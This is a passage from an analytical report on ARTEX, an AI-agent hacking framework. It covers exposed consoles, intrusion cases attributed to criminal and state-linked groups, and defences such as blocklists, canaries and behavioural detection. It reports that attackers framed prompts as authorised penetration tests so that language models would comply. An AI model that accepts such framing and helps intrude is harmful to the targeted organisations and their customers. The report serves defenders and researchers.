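The rows overlap, because CyberStrikeAI is one of the threats in the first row and a single host could appear in all four. The number of hosts with at least one of these features would be 230, or 15.7 per cent, even if the gateways and open directories were all on hosts outside the 155, so at least 84 per cent of the hosts had none.

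Oasis found CyberStrikeAI on about 1,000 servers and ARTEX at 359 addresses, and nine addresses had both. The overlap is certainly not chance, because random placement among 100 million servers would give an expected overlap of about 0.004 addresses. The two programs do much the same job, so a person who installs both is presumably comparing them or wants a second tool for cases where the first fails. An intruder, a hired tester and a researcher writing a comparison all have good reasons to do this, so the overlap is much better evidence of serious interest than of crime.

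Censys also found VShell, Cobalt Strike and AdaptixC2, which are tools for controlling machines after a break-in, on some of the hosts. These are more revealing because someone only trying out ARTEX has little use for them. They make it more likely that the operator carries out complete intrusions. Red teams also do this, with their clients' permission, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial product sold to them.

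Censys also applies the threat label to much milder software, such as ScopeSentry, the ARTEX developer's scanning tool. Defenders as well as attackers need to know an organisation's machines and their weaknesses. Somebody who found ARTEX through the developer's GitHub page could easily have installed ScopeSentry too, and Censys would then count the server among the 155. ScopeSentry could be the only other tool labelled a threat on at most 85 of the 155 hosts, because the other 70 had CyberStrikeAI. The true number must be lower, since other tools account for some of the 85.

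The label describes what a program can do, not what this operator has done with it. Censys did not observe anyone using the programs together, although TechRadar's wording implies that it did, and some of them may have been idle.

Two programs at one address may belong to different people. Hosting companies give a departing customer's address to the next one, so data from several weeks can combine two customers' software. Oasis's data covered eleven days, and Oasis warned that one server might have changed hands or run unrelated services. Changes of customer would have been much less common over the two days of Censys's scan.

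### Gateways and resold access to models

A gateway is a program that receives requests for language models and forwards them to one or more suppliers. With one, an ARTEX operator can switch all the agents from one model to another by changing a single setting. A gateway can also spread the work across many accounts, so the agents keep running when a supplier suspends one account. Resale software adds customer accounts, prices and billing, so the owner can sell access to others.

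Both have many ordinary uses. More and more developers in mainland China reach American models through what 장 calls AI relay services, which pass their requests on from abroad. In June, the Chinese authorities publicly warned about the risks, including leaks of personal information and illegal trade in data. *中 AI 기업들, 미국 AI 모델 우회 접근…가상자산 결제 암시장 확산* (안, 2026) reports that some Chinese AI companies use such services to train their own models, and that cryptocurrency is a main way to pay for them. A gateway on a server therefore fits an operator in China who wants access to Claude or GPT, whether for attacks or for writing software.

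An operator who buys access from a reseller doesn't need a gateway. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker behind the South Korean bank intrusions probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. Price or anonymity seems the more likely reason, because DeepSeek is a Chinese model and the attacker can't have been trying to get around American restrictions. An outside scan of the attacker's server would not reveal the reseller, whose software runs on its own machine. The count of 43 hosts therefore includes only operators who run their own gateways, and many more may buy access from resellers.

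Some of the 43 may belong to resellers who installed ARTEX as a sideline, or who offer it to customers along with access to models. These resellers would have set up the gateway before ARTEX, and someone other than the server's owner may be giving ARTEX its targets.

### Open directories

An open directory is a folder on a web server that lists its files to any visitor. People often create one by accident, for example by starting a simple file server to move a program between machines and forgetting to stop it. On 32 of the ARTEX hosts, Censys found open directories containing attack tools. Some were stagers, small programs that download a larger one onto the target, and others were implants, which maintain an intruder's access to a machine.

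Files like these are better evidence than a matching icon or a running service, because a researcher can examine what the operator has prepared. A stager on a web server implies that someone meant another computer to fetch it. It could still belong to a red team, but the innocent explanations for an unused copy of ARTEX are less plausible here.

Records of past work can reveal more about a server's operator than the tools on it. In the South Korean case, the attacker's open directories contained ARTEX configuration files and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, the targets in those records overlapped with those in earlier reports of the bank breaches. The overlap let researchers link the server to the intrusions with high confidence, which they could not have done from the server's country or its console's language.

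AhnLab also found directories with programs for attacking websites and for gaining administrator rights. One ARTEX variant, called Bob Research Labs, had files connected with malware for sending commands to infected systems, and signs that someone had exploited a flaw in an online-shopping platform. 최 reports that, as of 21 October, nobody had confirmed a successful attack or a victim from any of the variants, and that some of them were built for legitimate research.

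The 32 hosts are also an unusual sample, because their operators left folders open, a mistake that more careful people avoid. Their files may be a good guide to how careless operators work, but an experienced group could use the same tools every day without ever exposing a folder.

### The other 89 per cent

Censys found no other program that it classes as a threat on about 1,310 of the hosts. This doesn't show that their operators are harmless, because a scanner can identify only programs that accept connections from outside. A password-guessing tool that an agent starts from the command line accepts none, so a scan would miss it however often the operator used it. A program for controlling infected machines may be visible only while an operation is under way.

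An operator may need little attack software besides ARTEX. In the Soongsil University experiment, ARTEX took six minutes to obtain 100 people's personal records from the simulated target, given a single line of instructions. An operator could do the same to a badly protected company from a server with no other recognisable attack software.

The absence of other tools on a server barely changes the odds that it belongs to an attacker. If about half of the 1,465 hosts, 730, belonged to attackers, and these included all 155 hosts with a second threat, attackers would still run 575 of the other 1,310. The probability for a server without a second threat would therefore be 44 per cent instead of 50, even on the assumption most favourable to the theory that companion software identifies attackers. If some of the 155 belonged to testers, as seems certain, the drop would be even smaller.

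### Reading one server

If a server on PEG Tech's network in the United States has a Chinese console, first seen in late October, and a gateway for language models, its operator probably reads Chinese and wants to use several models, or at least one that is hard to reach from China. Many Chinese developers rent servers abroad and use gateways, so the location, console and gateway together support one conclusion about the operator's background. They provide almost no evidence about whether that person attacks anyone.

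If another 400 servers have the same layout, even the conclusion about the operator's background is less certain, because whoever made the template may have chosen the language and the gateway, and the customers who rent the servers could be anywhere. A researcher should then treat the 400 servers as one piece of evidence about language, however many addresses they add to the count.

Consider a hypothetical server on Tencent's network in China that has a console with an English title, VShell, and an open directory containing an implant and a session history that names a hospital in Brazil. VShell suggests that the operator controls machines after entering them, and the session history identifies a target, so it hardly matters that the Chinese address and the English title suggest different origins for the operator. The operator could still be a tester hired by the hospital, which the hospital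 could confirm or deny.

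## Who uses ARTEX according to intrusion reports and open consoles

Intrusion reports and records from inside consoles reveal much more about ARTEX operators than a scan can. They show that both criminals and government-aligned groups use the program. But they cover only a few operators, who are not a random sample.

### The South Korean bank attacks

The attacks on South Korean financial firms ran from late September to early October. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced them to a single address, which hosted an ARTEX installation. A document in an open folder there led to a second address, in Hong Kong, which held the attacker's Claude Code records.

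CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and is after money. In intelligence reports, moderate confidence usually means that the evidence is credible but doesn't rule out other explanations. The evidence for the motive is good, because the attacker asked Claude for help finding groups that trade in Korean data. This request also suggests that the attacker is new to that market, since an established seller would already have buyers.

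According to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026), CrowdStrike did not connect the attacks to any known group. The chat records included personal details that might be the attacker's, but two of them contradicted each other, and CrowdStrike could not firmly link the details to the attacker.

Shinhan Bank said the attacks exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 and KB Kookmin Bank 119. The FBI puts the total at about 67,000 people, so Shinhan and Yegaram account for roughly 97 per cent. The number of affected organisations is less certain, as a police investigation covers seven firms while Reuters counted at least nine targeted banks.

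### ConnectWise and Storm-0940

ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computers, including a service that backs up their Microsoft 365 data. In mid-October, attackers used stolen credentials from that service to get into ConnectWise customers' systems. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group active since 2021 that had been using ARTEX since at least September. The group targeted hundreds of organisations, including governments, arms and chip manufacturers, think tanks and charities.

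Storm-0940 spent four days trying passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed attempts, and the campaign did not succeed. The next day the group began the ConnectWise attack, in which Microsoft says it used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants (separate Microsoft 365 environments, usually one per organisation).

The FBI's alert of 13 November states that the compromise "enabled access to" 2,250 tenants. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert dated 19 November, has "attempted sign-ins to" instead, so the FBI seems to have corrected the sentence. Under the later wording, the attackers tried to sign in to 2,250 organisations, and an unknown share of them are victims.

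Greig reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the group's targeting failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations". Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised, and it noted that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone stole data.

Microsoft tied the campaign to Storm-0940 by matching addresses that ConnectWise had made public with addresses from its own investigations. The match is reasonable evidence that the same people carried out both sets of activity, although a rented server can change hands. It doesn't identify a sponsor, so the link to the Chinese state must come from what Microsoft already knew about the group. Neither Kapko nor Greig reports a confidence level for that link.

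### Crafty Falcon and the other groups

On 4 November India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, described attacks by a group it calls Crafty Falcon. The victims included digital lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* (Poireault, 2026). CERT-In had privately warned some of them in early October, but those companies hadn't finished fixing the weaknesses when the attackers came back.

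CERT-In found ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and a similar framework, Cairn, in Crafty Falcon's attacks, sometimes in combination, so some victims may not have been attacked with ARTEX. Nobody had documented the group before. Poireault notes that most earlier campaigns with these tools had links to actors based in China, but this is weak evidence that Crafty Falcon does too, because anyone can download all three.

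Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX*, published on 25 November 2026, gives the longest list of users, naming six groups. In its naming system, Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups it links to China, "Sleet" for those it links to North Korea, and a "Storm" number for groups it is still investigating.

| Operator | Reported by | Suspected state link |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Microsoft | China |
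| Crystal Typhoon | Microsoft | China |
| Salt Typhoon | Microsoft | China |
| Onyx Sleet | Microsoft | North Korea |
| Pearl Sleet | Microsoft | North Korea |
| Storm-3358 | Microsoft | Not clear from the name |
| Attacker on South Korean banks | CrowdStrike | None reported |
| Crafty Falcon | CERT-In | None reported |

The table's eight rows may represent as few as six separate operators, because security organisations name groups independently and the same people often have several names. For example, whoever attacked the South Korean banks could be Storm-3358 or Crafty Falcon, which also targets financial companies. Nothing published suggests that the bank attacker is either group, but nothing rules it out.

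At least six malicious operators are known, and the true number is surely higher. Arghire (2026), in *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks*, reports that an attack using ARTEX breached the security company Barracuda and that Chinese attackers are widely adopting the program. Greig mentions attacks on Japanese financial institutions and a report in which the security company Zscaler found targets in dozens of industries. The six groups may be behind some of these attacks, so the attacks can't simply be added to the total.

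Microsoft describes the six groups on its list as using ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. The FBI warns of a different danger, that ARTEX allows people with minimal expertise to run complex attacks, and Cisco Talos makes a similar point about the whole class of tools. Both accounts can be true. Microsoft has tracked several of these groups for years and can recognise their habits, but a beginner with no history is much harder to name, so a list of named groups will over-represent professionals.

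### The FBI's alerts

The alert of 13 November lists ten targeted sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. The list shows that the attacks are widespread, but not how many there were. A single group could have targeted most of these sectors, and Kapko reports that Storm-0940 alone targeted at least seven. The FBI says that a small group can now run several campaigns at once.

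According to Greig's report on the alert, criminals and nation-states are using ARTEX "prolifically". The FBI itself refers more vaguely to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". Its two main examples are the South Korean banks and ConnectWise, and its statement that some intrusions took under three hours matches what Microsoft said in October. Adding the FBI's cases to those of CrowdStrike and Microsoft could therefore count some intrusions twice.

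A second notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), followed on 5 December. It adds law enforcement to the list of targets and contains some new evidence, since it draws on reports to the FBI and the bureau's own investigations. But it covers AI-driven attacks in general and presents ARTEX as one example. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not name the agencies, identify the attackers or announce any arrests.

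The notice dates these campaigns to October at the latest, but the earlier alert reported ARTEX attacks beginning by August, so the October date presumably refers only to the campaigns the new notice covers.

The FBI also published 102 addresses connected with the attacks, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody has shown that these addresses had ARTEX consoles. Even if they all did, and all were in Intezer's data, they would account for only 1.2 per cent of the 8,427 consoles.

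People increasingly use the name ARTEX for AI attack tools in general as well as for the framework itself. KJLH's *What is ARTEX*, a radio station's copy of an ABC News article from 4 December, describes the name as synonymous with such tools. A victim who reports "an ARTEX attack" may therefore mean only that the attack seemed automated.

CERT-In was more careful in an advisory of 20 November, which reports "agentic offensive frameworks" in attacks on companies, government bodies and universities. It distinguishes these attacks from a separate series of payment frauds. The term could cover ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI or something else, so the framework attacks shouldn't count as ARTEX cases without further evidence.

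### Which language models attackers use

The FBI found that Chinese language models are the most common on installations that attackers control, and that the DeepSeek Flash family dominates. It says this is because the models are capable enough, cost relatively little, and have no observable safeguards against work that an operator presents as penetration testing.

The South Korean case fits this description. The attacker's ARTEX installation mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to Coker, and the attacker ran additional Claude Code sessions with GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and Grok 4.6, an American one. Claude Code can run models from other companies, so a record of a Claude Code session doesn't prove that Claude wrote the answers. Headlines about the attacker's use of Claude may overstate how much of the work Anthropic's model did.

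The choice of model does little to distinguish an attacker from a tester. A student paying for a first experiment has at least as much reason as a thief to want a cheap model, and a hired tester will also prefer one that doesn't interrupt authorised work with refusals. To use the model as evidence, researchers would need the same figures for lawful installations. If DeepSeek dominated there too, finding it on a server would not help them tell whether the operator was an attacker.

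### Inside the operators' consoles

Check Point looked inside attackers' consoles and found that an operator can set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement.

People who do little during a run can still be involved in other parts of the attack. The attacker who targeted the South Korean banks also worked in Claude Code and had to find a way to sell the data. Crafty Falcon tended to strike at weekends and on holidays, when fewer defenders were watching, and a person probably chose those times. In both cases, the agents seem to have taken over the laborious middle part of the attack.

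Nobody closely watched the agents in Storm-0940's failed password campaign. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that lockouts made up nearly 98 per cent of the activity, so the agents mostly kept trying accounts that had already stopped accepting passwords. An attentive operator would probably have stopped them. Most of the attempts were wasted, though news reports often cite their huge number as a sign of the tool's power.

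Accounts differ on which attack reached the often-repeated rate of 2,900 attempts a minute. Microsoft's summary combines it with the 2,250 tenants in the ConnectWise attack. In Kapko's more detailed account, it was the peak rate of failures in the earlier campaign against eight organisations. Both attacks may have reached that speed, but it seems more likely that the summary combined figures from different phases.

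### Lawful users

The developer's withdrawal statement, which Greig quotes, lists learning, research and authorised testing as purposes of ARTEX. A developer facing accusations has an obvious reason to say this, but some lawful use is well established. Soongsil University's experiment is one example, and The Hacker News attributes "many" of the consoles to researchers and red teams.

About a dozen security companies have published research on ARTEX, and they can account for only a small share of the consoles. Even if each company had ten copies exposed to the internet, that would be 120 addresses, or 1.4 per cent of the total. If "many" of the 8,427 are lawful, most of those must belong to companies' own security teams, independent testers, students and curious people. No one has surveyed people who installed ARTEX about what they did with it.

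Official advice may increase the number of lawful users. In its December notice, the FBI recommends automated testing because occasional tests by people measure only how well an organisation withstands attacks at human speed. The FBI doesn't recommend ARTEX, but a security team on a small budget could easily decide that the free program attackers are using is the best one to test against.

The same ARTEX installation can also be used both lawfully and unlawfully. A student might lawfully use it on a practice machine at home, then try it on a stranger's website the next day to see what happens. In most countries the second use is an attack, even if it fails and the student wants nothing from it. A researcher classifying consoles would have to decide whether one such attempt makes the student an attacker, and that decision could considerably change the share of consoles attributed to attackers.

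Even an operator's instructions may not show whether the operator had permission to test the target. CrowdStrike found that the attacker on the South Korean banks had written a penetration-testing prompt, and the FBI's account of DeepSeek explains why an attacker would do this. The words "authorised test" in a console could therefore come from a legitimate tester or from an attacker trying to get the model to comply. Researchers would have to ask the target whether it had agreed to the test, and nobody has published an estimate of the share of lawful use based on such checks.

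### From a few cases to 8,427 addresses

Intrusion reports can't show what share of ARTEX consoles attackers run, however many reports appear. An authorised test doesn't produce an intrusion report, so every operator in such a report is an attacker, whether attackers run 1 per cent of the consoles or 90 per cent.

More attackers may use ARTEX than the few groups named in reports. Many intrusions go unnoticed, and in others the victim never learns which program the attacker used, because ARTEX stays on the attacker's server. Each organisation that publishes reports also sees only some of the intrusions. Microsoft is well placed to notice attacks on Microsoft 365 accounts, and CERT-In hears mainly from Indian organisations. An operator who steals from small firms with no security provider may not appear in any report.

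Consoles that researchers can look inside are more promising evidence of who uses ARTEX, because they can include testers' consoles as well as attackers'. But researchers can usually look inside only when an operator has left something unprotected, and one group may be more careless than the other. The table uses invented rates for a hypothetical 1,000 consoles, half of them run by attackers.

| Attackers' consoles that are readable | Other consoles that are readable | Attackers' apparent share |
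|---|---|---|
| 10% (50 consoles) | 2% (10 consoles) | 83% |
| 5% (25 consoles) | 5% (25 consoles) | 50% |
| 2% (10 consoles) | 10% (50 consoles) | 17% |

The true share is 50 per cent in every row. It is unclear which row is closest to reality. Attackers have more reason to be careful because they have more to hide, but the one who robbed the South Korean banks left chat records in open folders. Students may be careless because they have nothing to lose. Researchers looking for attackers will also tend to write about the consoles where they find attackers.

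At least one exposed console belonged to a criminal, since the installation in the South Korean case also appeared in Censys's data. Check Point saw inside more than one attacker's console. The six groups on Microsoft's list presumably had at least one installation each, but some may have been behind firewalls, where the crawler couldn't count them. Even if all eight operators in the earlier table were separate and each had one exposed console, they would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the 8,427.

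There is no useful upper bound on the share of consoles used unlawfully. The statement that many consoles are lawful rules out a share close to 100 per cent, but not one of 50 or even 70 per cent. Comparing the FBI's 102 addresses with Intezer's data might raise the lower bound a little. A match would count only if the console was online during the attacks, because the FBI warns that an address may later pass to a harmless user.

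A random sample would be a much better basis for an estimate. Suppose investigators drew 200 of the 8,427 addresses and, with help from hosting companies and the organisations the agents had targeted, found that attackers ran 60 of them. If they could classify all the others as lawful, the attackers' share would be 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 points. But if they could confirm only 40 as lawful and learned nothing about the remaining 100, the share within the sample could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent. A larger sample wouldn't narrow that range unless the investigators also identified a larger share of the operators.

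Companies that supply language models could probably classify more operators than anyone scanning from outside, because they receive the agents' requests, which often name the target, and may have the customer's payment details. A supplier could choose ARTEX customers at random and ask the targets whether they had authorised the work. The result would apply only to that supplier's customers, so a survey of Anthropic's customers might reveal little about operators who use DeepSeek. It would also miss people who run a model on their own machines.

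## Whether lists of console addresses help defenders

The researchers who counted the 8,427 consoles also had their addresses, which are indicators, or traces of an attacker that defenders can search for or block. The Hacker News advises against relying on a list of these addresses. It argues that ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, that addresses change quickly, and that forks and rival frameworks keep appearing. It recommends watching for how the agents behave, which changes less from one fork to the next.

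### Blocking traffic and searching old logs

A defender can load the addresses into a firewall, which then refuses connections from them. This blocks an attack only if it comes from a listed address.

A defender can also search stored logs for past connections from listed addresses, but the list must show when each address hosted a console. If a crawler saw a console at one address from 10 to 18 October, a sign-in attempt from that address on 14 October deserves an investigation, but one on 2 September may have come from the server's previous customer.

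An old list still works for this purpose, because later events don't change who was using an address on 14 October. The Hacker News agrees that published indicators are worth checking against old logs. But the logs have to go back far enough. When the article appeared on 4 December, a company that keeps logs for 30 days could not have checked for contact before 4 November. More than half of the 8,427 addresses had probably already hosted a console by early November.

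Lawful consoles complicate the count, but they cause less trouble when a company searches its logs for the listed addresses. A researcher who tries ARTEX on a practice machine never contacts the company, so that console won't appear in the logs. If a match is a red team's console, the company can check whether it hired the team.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

Given the reported median lifespan of 8 days, half of a list of newly found consoles would be out of date after 8 days. That share falls to about four in ten if consoles too new to have lasted 8 days are excluded. A list of every console online on a given day would stay accurate longer because it would include more long-lived consoles. In late November, about 3,500 consoles were online and roughly 600 to 740 were disappearing each week, so such a list would lose about a fifth of its entries in a week.

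New consoles are a bigger problem for a list of console addresses than dead entries. Between 900 and 1,300 appeared every week, and a list can't include those that appeared after it was compiled.

| Age of the list | New consoles since then | Largest share of the 3,500 that the list could lack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 130–190 | 4–5% |
| 3 days | 390–560 | 11–16% |
| 7 days | 900–1,300 | 26–37% |

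The real shares would be a little lower, because some new consoles disappear within days. The crawler's delay has the opposite effect, because even today's list lacks any console the crawler hasn't visited yet.

A delay of a few days can make a list much less useful. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a CrowdStrike report on VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from 17 October. (This may be CrowdStrike's name for Storm-0940, since both groups date from 2021 and were attacking hundreds of organisations in October.) If the group spread its attacks evenly, a list that arrived after a week would have been too late for about 127 of the first 200 targets. It could still have helped the other 73 if the traffic came from a listed address.

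Other attackers' addresses vary just as much in how long they stay active. GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic, reports in its weekly bulletin *At The Edge Clear* (2026) that some groups of addresses stopped attacking within a day in late August while others continued. A list that defenders update daily would do little against the short-lived groups but could block the persistent ones.

### Where the attack traffic comes from

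As The Hacker News says, ARTEX runs on the attacker's side, and laboratory tests support this. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that the security companies NebuSec and Baldur Security each ran ARTEX against decoy systems. In both tests, the agents' commands ran in the ARTEX container, a closed-off environment on the operator's machine that also held the operator's passwords and keys.

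No ARTEX file reaches the victim, so lists of file hashes are of little use to defenders, but lists of console addresses may help. If the agents' commands run on the same machine as the console, their traffic will normally come from the console's address unless the operator routes it through another machine. That address may be the only trace in the victim's logs that anyone can connect to ARTEX.

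CrowdStrike traced the attacks on South Korean banks to one address with an ARTEX installation, and Censys's scans had recorded the exposed console. A bank with an up-to-date list of console addresses might have blocked at least part of the attack.

Blocking one address would barely delay more capable operators. In ReversingLabs' analysis of 184 builds from 11 forks, some agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. The Hacker News doesn't give the share of builds that did this, so this behavior could be typical of ARTEX or confined to a few skilled groups.

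Some attacks never reach the company's firewall. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers signed in to Microsoft's cloud, where their victims kept email and files. Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026), a guide for security teams, places nearly all the evidence in cloud sign-in and application records. A firewall rule would not have helped, but the sign-in records include addresses, so searching them could have found a match. Microsoft used matching addresses to connect the campaign to Storm-0940.

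Researchers could measure how often console lists would have helped by checking how many of the 102 attack addresses that the FBI published already had an exposed console when the attacks began. If 80 did, blocking consoles would be well worth the effort. If only five did, the list would be little use as a blocklist, though it might still help investigators.

### Forks and rival frameworks

Forks have had much less effect on lists of console addresses than on lists of file hashes, because an icon search also finds new forks unless someone has changed the icon. Hash lists go out of date because every altered build has a new hash, and the 184 builds that ReversingLabs examined average about 17 per fork.

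A stronger objection is that a list of ARTEX consoles omits servers that run only rival frameworks, such as PentAGI. Defenders can search for the other frameworks' icons too, as Intezer did for its comparison, but this works only for frameworks that somebody has already identified and that have a web console. Defenders who look for suspicious behaviour don't need to know which program is causing it.

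### Signs that victims can see

Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes ARTEX attacks as seen on victims' computers. Huntress, which monitors customers' computers for break-ins, recorded more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. The intruders also left recognisable strings of text and "intent IDs", which appear to be the framework's internal labels for its tasks.

Some of these signs will last longer than others. The strings and labels presumably come from ARTEX's code or its instructions to the model, so someone who forks the project could remove them, perhaps without meaning to. Like a file hash, they are easier to change than behaviour. The pace of commands is likely to remain a useful sign for longer, because speed is a large part of why people use agents. But administrators also run scripts that issue hundreds of commands an hour, so a security team has to know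 what is normal for a particular account or machine.

The Hacker News gives sign-in attempts exactly one second apart as another example. Focused Hunts recommends looking for new administrator rights and new passwords on existing applications, both of which Storm-0940 used to keep its access. Those changes are suspicious whatever software the intruder used, so a defender who looks for them will also catch intruders working by hand.

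Unlike a blocklist, behaviour-based detection works only once an attack is under way, which is its main disadvantage. The FBI calls ARTEX's traffic "forensically noisy" and expects it to trigger alerts, but warns that defenders may have too little time to respond. Some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours, so an alert left unread until morning would come too late.

Decoys could give defenders more of that time. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 test runs in AWS, Amazon's cloud. The company had planted canaries, which are fake passwords, files or other resources that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. The agents touched at least one in every run, usually within five minutes. An alert five minutes into a three-hour intrusion would leave defenders most of the three hours to respond.

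Tracebit recorded no misses in 59 runs, so the true miss rate under the same conditions is probably below about 5 per cent (3 divided by 59). The result could be very different on a large company's network, where an agent might find real passwords long before a fake one. This is still some of the best evidence for the behavioural approach, because Tracebit measured how often the method worked.

### The case for continuous scanning

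*ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026), published by Censys on 12 November, draws a different lesson from ARTEX. It argues that the program shows the limits of secondhand threat intelligence and that first-party scanning, in which the data provider scans the internet itself, is essential. Each time someone copies a list into another product, the entries get older, and often the dates disappear.

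Censys' *The End of Stale Indicators* argues more generally that addresses have a poor reputation as indicators because of the way people share them. Many lists contain addresses that attackers stopped using months earlier, so defenders are "blocking empty space". An address becomes useful when it comes with the date it went online, what it sent to the scanner, and which other programs were running there.

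The table of list ages partly supports Censys, since daily updates could cut the share of missing consoles from about a third to about a twentieth, apart from any that the scanner is slow to find. But continuous scanning doesn't help with traffic that an operator sends through other machines. Censys's scan also missed perhaps a third of the consoles online in early November, according to the estimate from Intezer's data, and scanning frequently with the same fingerprint would still miss most of those missed consoles.

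The two positions partly overlap. The Hacker News would keep lists for searching old logs, and Censys wants them to include details of how each server behaves. Focused Hunts prioritises behaviour but also publishes indicators. The main disagreement is about blocking. Censys thinks frequent scanning can keep addresses current enough to act on, while The Hacker News considers them a weak basis for defence.

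A company with a small security team may have to choose which defences to pay for. If a fresh list comes with a product it already owns, loading the list costs almost nothing and may stop careless attackers. Buying a list just for ARTEX is harder to justify until the company has good records of its cloud sign-ins and someone who can respond to an alert at night, since those also help against other attackers.

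Each company recommends something it sells. Intezer and Huntress sell detection, Tracebit sells decoys, and GreyNoise sells real-time blocklists. ReversingLabs uses its other research to promote behavioural intelligence and stored records of past activity. Censys sells feeds of attackers' servers, which it says it tracks by their "durable traits". This doesn't make their findings false, but a customer should ask how many real attacks each method would have stopped and how many false alarms it would have raised.

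### Notifying hosting companies

Researchers could also use the list to tell hosting companies which of their servers have consoles. Public registries of internet addresses normally include a contact for complaints, and the work would be easier because two companies host many of the consoles. By Alum's figures, reports to PEG Tech and Yancy Limited would have covered 44 per cent of the hosts that Censys found.

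No organisation appears to have announced such a campaign for ARTEX, or any results from one. The non-profit Shadowserver routinely sends network owners free reports about their own addresses, so some hosting companies may already know about their consoles. Crawl data alone wouldn't reveal the effect of these reports, because a console would disappear whether the hosting company suspended the customer or the customer deleted it.

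A hosting company would also need a reason to act, because running ARTEX isn't an attack and many customers use it lawfully. A matching icon might justify asking the customer about it, but suspending the server should require evidence, such as a complaint from a target. The company may be able to find such evidence itself by checking whether the server is making thousands of sign-in attempts on other people's systems.

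Some hosting companies would ignore the report. So-called bulletproof hosts rent servers to criminals and promise to disregard complaints. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes one called Virtualine, which boasted on a hacking forum about the complaints it had ignored. Prosecutors say it received complaints from authorities in three countries in January and didn't cut off the customer concerned. The FBI seized its web domain in October. Nothing published suggests that PEG Tech or Yancy Limited works this way.

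Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) adds that bulletproof hosts often work through layers of resellers and move customers between servers. New providers have replaced several of the dominant older ones, so closing one host may only send its customers to another.

Even a cooperative host may respond too late. If a crawler takes two days to find a console, a researcher one day to report it and the host five days to respond, about half of the consoles will be gone after those eight days. Notification would therefore work best for long-lived consoles. At least 1,458 stayed up for 30 days or more, long enough for even a slow host to investigate.
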